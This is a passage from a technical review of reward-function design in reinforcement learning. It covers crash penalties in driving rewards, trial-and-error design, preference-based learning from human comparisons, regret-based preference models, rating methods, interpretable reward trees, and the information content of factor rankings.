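A penalty of 20 would put the parked car ahead, but it would still be far too low. At 1 point per kilometre, a car that crashes once every 20 kilometres breaks even, so the reward favours driving over staying parked for any car that crashes less often than that. To demand 100,000 kilometres between crashes, the designer would need a penalty of 100,000. Knox and colleagues calculated this break-even rate for each of the nine reward functions. None required safer driving than their rough estimate for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old in the United States, and the strictest accepted 2,000 times as many crashes as that. (One of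 the nine was written for a racing video game, to which real safety standards don't apply.)

A practical reason to set a low crash penalty is that an untrained agent crashes constantly, and a heavy penalty may teach it never to move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a low penalty and raising it to its true value as the agent improves.

They also found that at least 13 of the 19 publications rewarded ways of driving as well as results, such as staying near the centre of the lane or not changing lanes. A penalty for changing lanes can discourage a car from moving away from an erratic driver. Eight research teams told them how they had designed their rewards, and all had adjusted the weights or factors by trial and error until the agent drove acceptably. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that researchers still pay too little attention to reward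 design for driving, and that conflicting objectives are hard to combine.

These results are stronger evidence against how people choose weights than against weighted sums themselves. Knox and colleagues found the crash problem by arithmetic, without training an agent. The same test works on a neural reward model, but it requires running the model on examples of both drives. A ranking with collisions first would place the parked car above the crashed one, but it wouldn't specify an acceptable crash rate.

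Knox and colleagues propose setting the weights less arbitrarily by expressing every factor in money. For example, the US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020, so a one-in-a-million reduction in the risk of death is worth $11.60. Other factors are harder to price, such as a passenger's fear when the car brakes late.

### What trial and error does

Booth, Knox and colleagues surveyed 24 experienced practitioners for *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (AAAI 2023) and found that 92% had used trial and error for their latest reward function.

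Their test task is a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. An agent has 200 steps and should spend as many of them as possible not hungry. It can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and at each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. A reward function for this task consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

Booth and colleagues used Q-learning, a standard algorithm, to train ten agents on each of 5,196 such functions. They scored the agents by their steps without hunger, ranked the reward functions by these scores, and repeated the process with other discount factors and learning rates. They then compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones. Tau was 0.07 between the rankings for discount factors of 0.99 and 0.8, and the highest value in any of these comparisons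 was 0.12. A reward function that did well in one setting was therefore hardly more likely than any other to do well in another.

Many of the 5,196 reward functions were arbitrary combinations that no designer would choose. But the rankings also agreed poorly when Booth and colleagues compared four learning algorithms using 107 reward functions written by experts. The highest tau was 0.25, and most values were close to zero.

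Those experts were 30 people from four American universities, mostly graduate students, who had an hour to choose a reward function, an algorithm and its settings. More than half (53%) submitted a reward function whose best policy was wrong in at least some layouts of the grid. Of the 22 who had tried several functions and submitted one that worked in the easier layouts, 15 (68%) had overfitted. Booth and colleagues counted an expert as overfitting if an earlier attempt did clearly better than the final choice with at least one of three standard algorithms. This test is fairly loose, because "clearly" meant 20,000 more steps without hunger out of a possible million, and the algorithms were not necessarily the ones the expert had been using.

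The 53% is more troubling, and the interviews help explain it. Most of the experts (83%) rated each situation by how good it was in itself and used the ratings as rewards. One gave $-1$ for being both hungry and thirsty and $+0.3$ for being only hungry, since that is better. The best policy under this reward is to stand at the water and drink forever, collecting 0.3 points per step. If the agent walks to the food, it may become thirsty on the way, and on a nine-step walk it has only a 39% chance of arriving without thirst. The expert had put the situations in a sensible order but hadn't considered how the rewards would add up.

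HERON's rule avoids this mistake if the segments are long enough to include both the walk and the meal, because it compares totals over whole segments.

### Finding the weights by asking questions

Two 2026 papers co-authored by Knox keep the weighted sum but replace trial and error with a procedure. Both derive the weights from comparisons between invented trajectories, each given as a list of factor totals, so nobody has to choose a weight directly.

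*A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) starts with the choice of factors. The designer lists the objectives of the task and keeps asking why each one matters, so "avoid tolls" might become "minimise cost". The designer then picks something measurable, such as the price of the trip in dollars.

The next step removes redundant factors. The designer draws a graph of which factors cause which and assigns each factor a cost of measurement. A factor is covered if the designer selects it or if all its direct causes are covered. An algorithm then finds the selection with the lowest total cost that covers every required factor. If waiting time at the junction depended only on queue length and light changes, selecting those two would cover it. This step might have caught the overlap in the traffic formula. But a weighted sum of queue length and light changes can replace waiting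 time exactly only if waiting time is a weighted sum of the two, and a graph of causes doesn't show whether it is. The step can also replace a result that people care about with one of its causes, which resembles the rewards for ways of driving that Knox and colleagues criticised.

The last step finds the weights. Suppose a minute of waiting is worth between 0 and 2 queueing cars. The algorithm asks whether the person would accept 10 more cars in the queue to save 10 minutes of waiting. A yes means a minute is worth more than one car, so the next question offers 15 more cars for the same 10 minutes. Each answer halves the range, which is about 0.002 wide after ten answers. With more factors, each answer rules out some of the remaining combinations of weights. Shi and Knox use existing algorithms for which the number of questions grows only slightly faster than the number of factors.

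Because every question cuts through the remaining region, no answer can contradict the earlier ones. Shi and Knox present this as an advantage, but it also means that later answers can't reveal a mistake. One wrong answer permanently excludes the true weights. Mistakes also become more likely as the region shrinks, because the two options become almost equally good. The paper contains proofs and worked examples but no experiment, so how often people would make such mistakes is unknown.

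*Specifying Reward Functions for RL without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, 2026) presents a method called EARS and tests it in experiments. First, two language models talk, one playing a person with a stake in the task and the other a facilitator. The models agree on a small set of factors, write code to measure each one, and guess the range of its total over a whole run. EARS then draws random totals from these ranges to make imagined trajectories. It picks the pair whose ranking is most uncertain under the current weights, asks for a preference, and refits the weights. The two trajectories differ in at most two factors, which should make them easier to compare.

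Some imagined trajectories are physically impossible, such as a pandemic with very few critical cases and nothing to keep the number low. A preference between such trajectories can still help determine the weights, and nobody has to run a dangerous policy to produce examples.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested EARS on simulators for pandemic lockdowns, insulin doses and self-driving cars on a motorway, with two reference rewards for each. They ranked 500 simulated trajectories by the learned reward and by the reference reward, and measured the agreement with Kendall's tau. With 2,000 comparisons labelled by the reference reward, agreement was 0.73 and 0.94 for the two pandemic rewards and 0.74 and 0.71 for insulin. The reference reward couldn't score imagined trajectories directly, so the researchers used a substitute to label them. The agreement figures may be somewhat too high because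 the substitute was fitted to the same trajectories used for the final test.

In a more practical version, a language model labelled the pairs after reading a plain description of the goals. For one insulin reward, agreement was 0.85, compared with 0.27 when a language model wrote the reward function directly from the same description. For one of the motorway rewards, writing the function directly did better, with agreement of 0.27 compared with roughly zero for EARS.

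Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues did not train agents on the learned rewards, because training in these simulators takes a lot of computation. No person labelled the pairs, and the paper leaves open whether people can reason sensibly about trajectories that could never happen.

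## The case for asking people to compare behaviours

Hand-set weights and importance rankings both need a list of measured factors, and for some tasks nobody can write one. Suppose an engineer wants a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips. A formula would have to combine joint angles, heights and speeds so that a full turn with an upright landing scores higher than a fall or half a flip. But the engineer can tell in seconds which of two video clips looks more like a backflip.

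*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) presents a method that relies on good behaviour being easier to recognise than to describe. The person judging the behaviour doesn't need to know how to control the robot, or anything about reinforcement learning.

The argument also applies to tasks that do have factors. At the junction, pedestrians might start crossing on red because the lights keep them waiting too long. None of the six factors measures this, so no ranking of the six can penalise it. A person who watches two recordings can prefer the one where this doesn't happen.

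### How the 2017 method works

Three processes run at the same time. In the first, the agent acts and trains on the current reward model. In the second, the algorithm shows a person pairs of one- or two-second clips of the agent's behaviour. The person picks the better clip, calls them equally good, or says they can't compare them, in which case the algorithm drops the pair. The third process refits the reward model to all the answers so far, using the Bradley-Terry formula.

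Christiano and colleagues adjusted the formula for careless answers by assuming that people answer at random 10% of the time. The clip with the higher predicted reward then has at most a 95% chance of being chosen, however large the gap, so one wrong answer adds at most about 3 to the loss. Without this adjustment, a wrong answer on a pair with a gap of 10 would add 10.

The algorithm fits three reward models, each to a different random sample of the answers. It then draws ten times as many candidate pairs of clips as it will show, and picks the pairs on which the models disagree most. A pair is worth asking about if the models give the first clip a 90%, 50% and 10% chance of being preferred, but if all three give it 90%, the answer will probably change little. Disagreement is a rough guide to how useful a question is, and on some tasks Christiano and colleagues found that it did worse than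 choosing pairs at random.

The person has to keep comparing behaviours while the agent trains. When the researchers collected all the comparisons at the start, some agents playing the video game Pong learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, so they kept the ball in play endlessly. HERON repeats its loop for the same reason.

### What the agents learned

The first tests used tasks with a known reference reward, which the researchers hid from the agent. On eight simulated robotics tasks, agents trained on 700 human answers nearly matched agents trained on the reference reward. Most of the answers came from contractors who had read one or two sentences about the task.

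Results were more mixed on seven Atari games, with 5,500 human answers each. Agents trained on human answers usually did about as well as agents trained on the same number of simulated answers computed from the reference reward, or slightly worse. On Space Invaders and Breakout, even agents trained on simulated answers never matched ordinary training. With human answers, the agent failed to get past the first level of Qbert, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing. In the racing game Enduro, the agent trained on human answers did better than one given ordinary training with the same type of algorithm. An agent earns no reference reward in Enduro until it passes a car, which it rarely does by accident, but people preferred clips in which it was getting closer to passing one.

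The backflip took 900 answers and less than an hour. The researchers gave these answers, and each of the paper's results with human answers comes from a single training run, so the results show that the method can work but not how reliably it does.

Developers of language models, including those behind ChatGPT, later adopted the approach and had people compare whole replies. In robotics, algorithms such as PEBBLE (2021) and SURF (2022) were designed to need fewer labels. A review of this work from 2012 to 2024, which Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026) cite in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, found that researchers had tested fewer than half of the proposed algorithms on people other than themselves.

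### What a label costs

The contractors in the 2017 experiments took three to five seconds per answer. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 labels took about five hours of work, which would cost $36 at the US minimum wage, or less than a cent per label. The computing for an Atari run cost about $25.

HERON's rule can label all 499,500 pairs from a thousand segments. A person would need 555 hours to do the same at four seconds a pair, which would cost about $4,000. Nobody would ask a person to label that many, but the time and cost of labelling even a small share add up over several rounds.

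Two seconds of video is also too short to judge a traffic light. Christiano and colleagues found that beyond a certain clip length, the time people need to compare two clips grows roughly in proportion to that length. If an engineer watched ten-minute recordings at ten times normal speed, each pair would take two minutes, and 700 pairs would take 23 hours of the engineer's paid time.

A person's choice between two clips can reflect anything they notice in them, including things nobody thought to measure. It can also reflect a trade-off that changes with the situation. Someone might put short queues first on most days but prefer the longer queue when the alternative is a string of emergency stops. A fixed ranking with fixed margins can't represent that exception. But each label records only which clip the person preferred, not why, so the reward model needs many labels to learn what the person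 cared about, and inputs that capture it.

### Do people add up the reward?

The standard method assumes that people prefer the clip with the higher total reward. In their 2022 paper on preference models, Knox and colleagues argue that people judge the quality of the decisions instead. They measure this by regret, which is how much return the agent has given up compared with acting perfectly. Let $V^*(s)$ be the best return the agent can expect from state $s$. If actions have predictable results, the regret of a segment is

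$$\text{regret}(\tau)=V^*(s_{\text{start}})-\Big(\sum_{t\in\tau} r_t+V^*(s_{\text{end}})\Big).$$

Suppose a robot is five steps from its goal and each step gives a reward of $-1$, so $V^*(s_{\text{start}})=-5$. If the robot takes two steps towards the goal, it collects $-2$ and has three steps left, so the regret is $-5-(-2-3)=0$. If it takes two steps away, it also collects $-2$ but has seven steps left, so the regret is 4. Both segments have the same total reward, but most people would prefer the first. When outcomes depend on chance, regret uses the expected result of each action, so buying a lottery ticket usually counts as a mistake even if the ticket wins.

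The difference would matter at the junction. One clip might start with 40 waiting cars, which the lights clear as fast as possible. Another might show three cars on a quiet night waiting at a red light for no reason. The second has the lower queue total, but the lights did a better job in the first. HERON's rule would rank the second higher, since it too counts only what happens inside the clip.

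To test the idea on people, Knox and colleagues recruited subjects through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. The subjects learned to steer a delivery van around a ten-by-ten grid. Rewards were expressed in dollars, with 50 for reaching the destination, minus 50 for hitting a sheep, and small amounts for road surfaces, coins and roadblocks. Each subject then compared 40 to 50 pairs of segments. After the researchers removed subjects who had misunderstood the task, 1,812 preferences from 50 people remained.

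Regret predicted the answers better, with an average loss of 0.57 on answers held back from fitting, compared with 0.62 for summed reward and 0.69 for guessing. The gain is modest, equivalent to giving each actual answer a probability of about 57% instead of 54%, and neither formula predicts individual answers well.

With 18 to 90 labels, the regret formula led to near-optimal driving more often than the other formula, but with about 180 or more, both did. However, computing regret requires the best possible return under each candidate reward, which is slow and hard in large tasks. The subjects also knew the reward in dollars, so the experiment tests how people apply a known goal. People who are still working out what they want might answer differently.

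### What this means for the fitted reward

If people judge by regret but the algorithm assumes they add up reward, the function it fits isn't really a reward. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, show that it approximates the optimal advantage, which measures how much worse an action is than the best one available. The best action in any state scores 0, and all others score below 0.

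An agent that treats exact advantages as rewards still learns the right policy, and learns it easily, because the best action always has the highest immediate score. This helps explain why the 2017 method works despite a doubtful assumption. But fitted advantages contain errors. If the errors give a small positive total reward to a sequence of moves that ends where it began, the agent may maximise its reward by repeating that sequence forever.

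The 2022 paper also proves that comparisons based on summed reward can leave out information the agent needs, such as the reward function's zero point. Suppose a robot loses 1 per step until it reaches its goal. Adding 2 to every step's reward changes no comparison between clips of equal length, but it turns the loss into a gain, so the best policy is now to avoid the goal. The problem disappears if every run lasts equally long, as it can for a traffic light, but it remains for a car whose run ends when it reaches its destination.

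A second proof shows that labels without noise can be insufficient to determine the best choice. Suppose an agent can take a safe reward of 0 or a gamble with equal chances of winning 11 or losing 10. It should gamble, since the gamble gains 0.5 on average. If the win were worth 9, it should take the safe reward. A judge who always picks the higher reward ranks winning above safety and safety above losing in both cases, so the labels can't distinguish them. If the judge made more mistakes on pairs with closer rewards, those mistakes would give some information about the sizes of the gaps. HERON's labels contain no such mistakes, so it could have this problem in a task with similar gambles.

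People's way of judging isn't fixed either. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) found that subjects followed a chosen formula closely if they saw the relevant totals or were trained in it. Changing only the wording of the question had a less consistent effect. In a follow-up, subjects trained on one task failed to follow one of the formulas on a new task, possibly because of fatigue. Another option is to change the formula again. *SP3O* (2026) proposes one between summed reward and regret, in which the person judges what would happen next under the agent's current policy rather than a perfect one.

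### Getting more from each answer

A comparison conveys at most one bit of information, and a person shown two terrible clips can't say that both are terrible. In a January 2026 paper, Kharyal and colleagues have people rate single clips in ordered classes such as "bad", "neutral" and "good". If someone sorts 100 clips evenly into five classes, the ratings order 4,000 of the 4,950 possible pairs.

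The R4 algorithm takes one clip from each class, ranks the clips by the reward model's predicted returns, and penalises the mean squared difference between each clip's rank and its class. If three clips have classes 1, 2 and 0 but the model ranks them 0, 2 and 1, the loss is $(1+0+1)/3\approx 0.67$. R4 smooths the ranks so that small changes to the model change the loss.

Experiments with simulated feedback tested R4 against four rival methods, three of which used comparisons, on six robotics tasks. Agents trained with R4 learned significantly faster than those trained with any rival method on three of the tasks, and reached significantly higher final returns on four. Each method had the same number of labels, although a comparison requires watching two clips and a rating requires only one.

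In the user study, eight people rated clips of a robot arm reaching for a target, clips of a hopping robot, or both. Kharyal and colleagues trained reward models on 100 ratings per person and task. On the arm, the average final return was $-27.7$ with R4 and $-44.6$ with an older rating method ($p=0.005$). On the hopper, it was 1,410 with R4 and 724 with the older method ($p=0.006$). Participants reported a low workload, about 2 on a scale from 1 to 7, though the first three did not receive the survey.

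The study had no group that compared pairs, so it doesn't show that people teach better by rating. Christiano and colleagues had found people more consistent when comparing clips than when scoring them. The study's participants also had a lot of help. The instructions for the arm were already close to a ranking: staying at the target was better than reaching it several times, which was better than reaching it once and leaving.

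Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, try to choose better questions instead. Their robot first uses demonstrations to learn a weighted sum of features, such as its distance from a person or a laptop. People tend to neglect some features when they demonstrate a task, which leaves misleading evidence about those features' weights. An earlier method sorts the features into well taught, poorly taught and irrelevant. The new algorithm keeps what it learned about the well-taught features, discards what it learned about the poorly taught ones, and assumes weights near zero for the irrelevant ones. It then asks for the comparisons that should most reduce its remaining uncertainty, and can tell the person which feature to concentrate on.

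In simulation, resetting the beliefs in this way raised the reward by 13.0% after five questions and 11.3% after ten, compared with standard question selection. The largest gain was 30.8%, after four questions in one setting. In a separate study, 12 people each tried the old and reset beliefs, both with and without the hint about where to look. For each of these four combinations, they answered ten questions on each of two tasks. The reset and the hint each improved the learned reward ($p<0.001$ for both), and they worked better together. The hint also reduced the workload people reported.

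All four combinations used the correct list of poorly taught features, which a real robot would have to guess. The hint also limits what the robot can learn, since an answer about distance from the person alone can't show how much that distance matters relative to keeping the cup upright. In simulations with one poorly taught feature, the reward peaked after a few hinted questions and then fell. One participant was unsure how much priority to give the named feature over the others.

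Merker and colleagues also assume that someone has already supplied the candidate features. Their method needs far fewer answers than the 900 used to teach the backflip, but it can't learn to penalise anything those features don't cover.

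## Learned rewards in the form of decision trees

Most reward models are neural networks, which nobody can check by reading their parameters. HERON contains a comparison tree but uses it only to label pairs of segments. In the traffic experiments of Bukharin and colleagues, the agents got their rewards from a three-layer neural network trained on those labels. An engineer can see from the tree why one segment beat another, but can't see from it what the network learned from the labels.

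*Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions* (Bewley and Lecue, 2022) introduced reward trees, in which the learned reward function is a decision tree. At each step, the tree tests the state and action, for example by checking whether the queue is shorter than five cars. The answers lead to a leaf that holds the reward for that step. Unlike a comparison tree, which takes two segments and picks the preferred one, a reward tree takes one step and returns a number.

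A designer could use HERON and reward trees together, since fitting a reward tree requires only labelled pairs and HERON's rule could supply them. The researchers who developed reward trees took their labels from people or from a reference reward.

### Fitting the tree

The small adjustments that train a neural network don't work for a tree's thresholds. Moving a threshold from 5 cars to 5.1 usually changes nothing, which gives the algorithm no indication of which direction is better. *Reward Learning with Trees* (Bewley, Lawry and colleagues, 2022) refines Bewley and Lecue's solution, which fits the tree in four stages.

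Suppose an engineer compares ten-step recordings of the junction from Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday. She prefers Monday's recording to both of the others, and Tuesday's to Wednesday's. The first stage estimates a return for each whole recording, using the Bradley-Terry formula with one adjustable number per recording in place of a reward model. The algorithm then rescales these numbers so that they have the same sign and their standard deviation equals the average recording length. The rescaled estimates are about 24 for Monday, 12 for Tuesday and 0 for Wednesday.

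The second stage calculates a reward for each leaf. It divides every recording's return equally among its steps, so each step gets 2.4 on Monday, 1.2 on Tuesday and 0 on Wednesday. A leaf's reward is the average over all the steps that fall into it:

$$r_l=\frac{\sum_i n_{il}\,g_i/T_i}{\sum_i n_{il}},$$

where $g_i$ is the estimated return of recording $i$, $T_i$ is its number of steps, and $n_{il}$ is how many of those steps fall into leaf $l$. Suppose the tree's only test is whether the queue is shorter than five cars, and this is true of 8 steps on Monday, 5 on Tuesday and 2 on Wednesday. The short-queue leaf gets $(8\times 2.4+5\times 1.2+2\times 0)/15=1.68$, and the long-queue leaf gets 0.72. Adding up the leaf rewards gives 14.9 for Monday, 12 for Tuesday and 9.1 for Wednesday, which matches the engineer's order.

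The third stage chooses the tests. The tree starts as a single leaf, which gives all three recordings the same return and therefore predicts none of the preferences. The algorithm tries splitting on every feature at many thresholds and keeps the split that leaves the fewest wrong predictions. The queue test predicts all three preferences correctly. Suppose the algorithm also tries a test of whether the lights changed during the step, which is true of three steps on Monday, one on Tuesday and two on Wednesday. That test would wrongly put Wednesday above Tuesday, so the algorithm keeps the queue test. It continues splitting until no single split reduces the errors or the tree reaches a size limit. Bewley and Lecue originally chose splits that made the estimated returns within each leaf as similar as possible. That rule is faster to compute but less directly related to the preferences.

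In the last stage, the algorithm prunes the tree by removing tests one at a time until a single leaf remains. It scores each tree along the way by its errors plus a small penalty per leaf, and keeps the tree with the lowest score. In the example, removing the queue test would make all three predictions fail, so the test stays.

Dividing the return equally among the steps is crude. Monday's two steps with a long queue get 2.4 each, as if they had helped to make Monday the best day. Bewley and Lecue found that more sophisticated ways of dividing the credit were less robust, but equal division caused some of their method's failures.

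### Trees against neural networks

Bewley and Lecue tested their method on four simulated tasks: balancing a pendulum, landing a spacecraft, driving a car to a goal, and crossing a maze containing lava to reach food. They trained each tree on 600 to 620 comparisons, about an hour of human work. When they used the reference reward to make the comparisons, the pendulum and car agents did as well as agents trained on the reference reward itself, and the spacecraft and maze agents did slightly worse. When 62 people made the comparisons instead, the pendulum and spacecraft agents still did nearly as well, but the car and maze agents failed. In most recordings where the maze agent reached the top third of the maze, it went on to the food, so the tree gave a high reward to that entire third. The agent trained on this reward went there and never continued to the food.

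In another test, one person answered questions while the agent was training. When the questions stopped after 100 episodes, the tree rewarded the spacecraft for being near the ground at any speed, and it crashed. Spreading the same number of questions over more of the training produced a tree that penalised fast descent, and the landings became softer.

Bewley, Lawry and Richards (2023), in *Learning Interpretable Models of Aircraft Handling Behaviour by Reinforcement Learning*, wanted to capture how experts judge the flying of fast jets. Their experiments, which also appear in the 2022 paper on fitting, compared trees with neural networks on three simulated tasks: flying in formation behind another jet, chasing one that turns at random, and approaching a runway. They used a reference reward instead of pilots to judge 1,000 comparisons of 200 flights, and the reward models could use 30 features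 of the flight. The table gives the agent's median loss of return over ten runs, where 0 means that it did as well as an agent with direct access to the reference reward and 1 means that it did no better than random.

| Task | Neural network | Reward tree | Reward tree, original splitting rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow | 0.000 | 0.120 | 0.284 |
| Chase | −0.030 | 0.040 | 0.126 |
| Land | 0.014 | 0.050 | 0.062 |

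The neural networks outperformed the trees on all three tasks, though the gap was small on Chase and Land. The trees did worst on Follow, which has the simplest reference reward, a weighted sum of distance, closing speed and orientation error. A tree with about 20 leaves can only approximate this smoothly changing sum in steps, so an agent that gets slightly closer to the other jet may get no extra reward. Bewley and colleagues suggest that the gap shrinks as the reference reward becomes less linear, but add that this needs more experiments.

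On Follow and Land, the trees predicted more of the comparisons correctly than the networks did, but agents trained with the trees performed worse. Ranking whole flights correctly is evidently not enough to guide an agent from one step to the next. With either kind of model, performance dropped little when there were only 250 comparisons or when fewer than about 20% of the answers were wrong.

Kalra and Brown (2023), in *Can Differentiable Decision Trees Enable Interpretable Reward Learning from Human Feedback?*, avoid the separate stages by making the tests soft. Each test sends a state to the left with probability

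$$p(\mathbf{x})=\sigma\big(\beta(\mathbf{x}\cdot\mathbf{w}+b)\big),$$

where $\mathbf{x}$ is the input, $\mathbf{w}$ and $b$ are learned, and $\beta$ controls how sharp the test is. The tree's output is the average of all the leaf rewards, weighted by the probability of reaching each leaf. A small change in $\mathbf{w}$ now changes the reward slightly, so the whole tree can learn by small adjustments, as a neural network does. After training, a designer can keep the average or use only the most probable leaf, which is easier to interpret.

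Kalra and Brown tested their trees on CartPole, where a moving cart balances a pole, on grids where each square shows a handwritten digit and gives a reward equal to that digit, and on two Atari games. All the labels came from reference rewards or existing datasets. The Atari results below are averages over the middle half of the runs, using the better of two ways of training the tree for each type of output.

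| Task | Tree, average of leaves | Tree, most probable leaf | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole (out of 200) | 190.9 | 200.0 | 156.3 |
| Digits 0–3 (% of best return) | 98.1 | 95.3 | 99.5 |
| Digits 0–9 (% of best return) | 97.3 | 92.9 | 97.7 |
| Breakout (score) | 29.3 | 16.6 | 48.9 |
| Beam Rider (score) | 94.9 | 64.1 | 254.9 |

The trees performed about as well as neural networks on the simple tasks but clearly worse on the Atari games. On Breakout, one version of the tree had a higher plain average than the network, 83.5 against 58.3, but its results varied enormously between runs. The trees' best Atari results came from averaging the leaves, which makes it impossible to trace a reward to a single path through the tree.

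### What a reader can find in a tree

The failed car shows how a tree can help people find faults in a learned reward. Its tree correctly gave the highest reward for being close to the goal. Further down, however, it penalised leaving a narrow corridor and, within the corridor, rewarded facing away from the goal. Bewley and Lecue traced the corridor to the recordings. The car always started facing right and reached goals on that side more easily, so most successful cars had driven straight ahead and rarely left the corridor. The tree therefore penalised leaving it, even though staying inside was not why those cars had succeeded.

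On CartPole, the reference reward requires the pole to stay upright and the cart to stay on a section of track. Kalra and Brown's tree tested the pole's angle but had no clear test for the cart's position. In the training data, the pole nearly always fell long before the cart left the track, so the labels contained little information about position. Agents trained on this tree did very well from the usual starting point. When they started at the edge of the track, they scored about 8 out of 200, compared with 172 for agents trained on the reference reward. Agents trained on the neural network's reward scored only 21, so the tree was no better a reward here. However, the tree's flaw was visible before any agent had trained on it.

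A tree also lets researchers trace a reward back to the comparisons behind it. Bewley and colleagues did this for a 17-leaf tree from the Chase task. One leaf gave a very low reward for flying below an altitude of 50, the limit in the reference reward. They found 49 comparisons between flights that entered this leaf and flights that entered the neighbouring one, and in all 49 the preferred flight under the reference reward was the one that stayed out of the low-altitude leaf. They also found two weaknesses. The tree had not learned the ideal distance of 20 from the other jet, since its lowest threshold for distance was 43.3, and one leaf's reward was based on a single step of a single flight.

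Larger trees are harder to read. Kalra and Brown's tree for the digits 0–9 had 15 tests, and they found it difficult to say exactly how it worked. Their Atari trees took screen images as input, so they had to guess what each test did from the screens it sent most strongly to either side. In Beam Rider, the tree apparently gave no reward for destroying an enemy ship because it did not distinguish the yellow flash of the ship's destruction from the one that appears when the player loses a life.

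In all of these cases, the researchers read the trees themselves and already knew what the reward should be. These papers don't test whether a traffic engineer or a pilot would notice the same mistakes.

### Tree-structured rewards since 2025

More recent work on language models comes closer to HERON's comparison tree. Li (2025) fitted trees to people's preferences between pairs of answers in HelpSteer2, a dataset with the same five factors as the HelpSteer data that Bukharin and colleagues used. Each tree tests the differences between the two answers' ratings, in at most three levels, and its leaves hold the probability that people prefer the first answer. These trees are learned from people's choices, whereas HERON's comes from a ranking of the factors.

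Li also built a reward model in which a language model predicts the five ratings and a tree turns them into a preference. In January 2025 it scored 95.4 on RewardBench, a test of reward models, compared with 94.3 for the model Li started from. Some of the gain may come from the extra training on ratings. Only the tree is readable, because a network with 27 billion parameters produces the ratings. *Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks* (2025) also predicts readable concepts such as helpfulness and correctness, but does not use a tree. Its algorithm chooses which concept labels to request, since labelling every concept in every pair would cost too much.

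Other recent work uses decision trees for different purposes. *DT-PBO* (2025) learns them directly from comparisons, but uses them to search for the option a person likes best, not to train an agent. *Improving the Intrinsic Interpretability of Differentiable Decision Trees through Euclidean Feature-Concentration Regularisation* (October 2026) uses a tree as the policy rather than the reward, and encourages each soft test to depend mainly on a few features. This would also help with soft reward trees, whose tests can mix all the inputs.

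### Is the top split the top priority?

Li's tree for human preferences tests helpfulness first, then correctness, then coherence, and Li interprets this order as people's priorities. Bukharin and colleagues ranked correctness above helpfulness for their language-model experiment. Their ranking may still be right, because the helpfulness rating in HelpSteer2 measures how helpful an answer is overall, and an answer full of errors would presumably score badly on it. Helpfulness can therefore be the best predictor of people's choices even if nobody would accept a less correct answer in exchange for a more helpful one.

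A fitting algorithm puts a test at the top of the tree because that test explains many labels. How many it explains depends on how much people care about the feature and how often the feature differs between recordings. Suppose every step with a long queue lowers the reward by 1 point and every emergency stop lowers it by 10, but only 2% of recordings contain a stop. Queue length will decide most comparisons, so the algorithm will probably put the queue test at the top and the test for stops further down, if it includes one at all. The size of the penalty for a stop appears only in the leaf rewards, and only if the algorithm has estimated them well.

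The CartPole tree had no clear test for whether the pole was upright, even though that requirement is strict. The tree for the Chase task could easily have missed the altitude limit in the same way. The reference reward subtracted 100 points for each step that broke the limit, by far its largest fixed penalty, but only four of the 200 flights entered the low-altitude leaf. If none had, the tree could not have learned the limit from any comparison.

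The choice of factor can also be arbitrary when factors rise and fall together. In the junction example, suppose waiting time was short in nine steps on Monday, five on Tuesday and one on Wednesday. A test of waiting time would then predict all three preferences, just as the queue test does, and there would be no basis for choosing between them. Li refitted each tree 100 times on reshuffled data and averaged how much each factor contributed, which makes the result less dependent on chance. But if two factors move together throughout the data, reshuffling can't separate them. The engineer would have to compare recordings in which the factors conflict, such as one with a shorter queue and one with less waiting.

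## Whether a ranking holds enough information, and whether people can give it

HERON asks a person to rank the reward factors directly. This avoids inferring priorities from a fitted tree, whose top test isn't always anyone's top priority. HERON therefore depends on how much information a ranking holds and whether people can give one they would stand by.

### How much an order leaves open

There are 720 ways to rank six factors, so a ranking conveys at most $\log_2 720\approx 9.5$ bits. A trajectory comparison conveys at most one bit, so replacing a ranking would take at least ten comparisons. But six weights determine five exchange rates between factors, which a ranking doesn't include. Specifying all five would take about 16.6 bits, even with just ten candidate values for each.

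Suppose each of the six factors has a score from 0 for its worst reading to 1 for its best, and the weights are positive and add up to 1. Each ranking is then consistent with 1/720 of the possible sets of weights. Even so, the top factor's weight can be anywhere from one sixth to 1, and the second factor's anywhere from 0 to one half.

Two engineers, Ana and Ben, can therefore give the same ranking but want different behaviour. Both rank queue length first, waiting time second and emergency stops last.

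| | Queue length | Waiting time | Emergency stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's weights | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Ben's weights | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| Segment G's scores | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Segment H's scores | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Ana's weights give G the higher total, 0.86 to 0.66, and Ben's give H the higher total, 0.78 to 0.58. HERON's rule gives both engineers the same label for the pair, so the label is wrong for one of them. The rule picks G if the margin for queue length is below 0.4, and H if that margin is wider and waiting time decides.

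A ranking can settle some pairs of segments without any weights. If we add up one segment's advantages over the other, from the most important factor down, and the running total never falls below zero, then no weights consistent with the ranking can give the other segment a higher reward. This works because every such set of weights is a blend of simple ones: all the weight on the top factor, half on each of the top two, a third on each of the top three, and so on. G's advantages over H are 0.4, −0.6 and −0.6. The running total is 0.4 after one factor but −0.2 after two, so the ranking does not settle this pair.

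If the differences on six factors are independent, equally spread and as likely to be positive as negative, the running total keeps the same sign in about 45% of pairs. HERON's rule, with its default margins, labels about 98% of pairs under similar assumptions. So more than half of its labels depend on the margins and the decision to stop at the first clear difference, rather than on the ranking alone.

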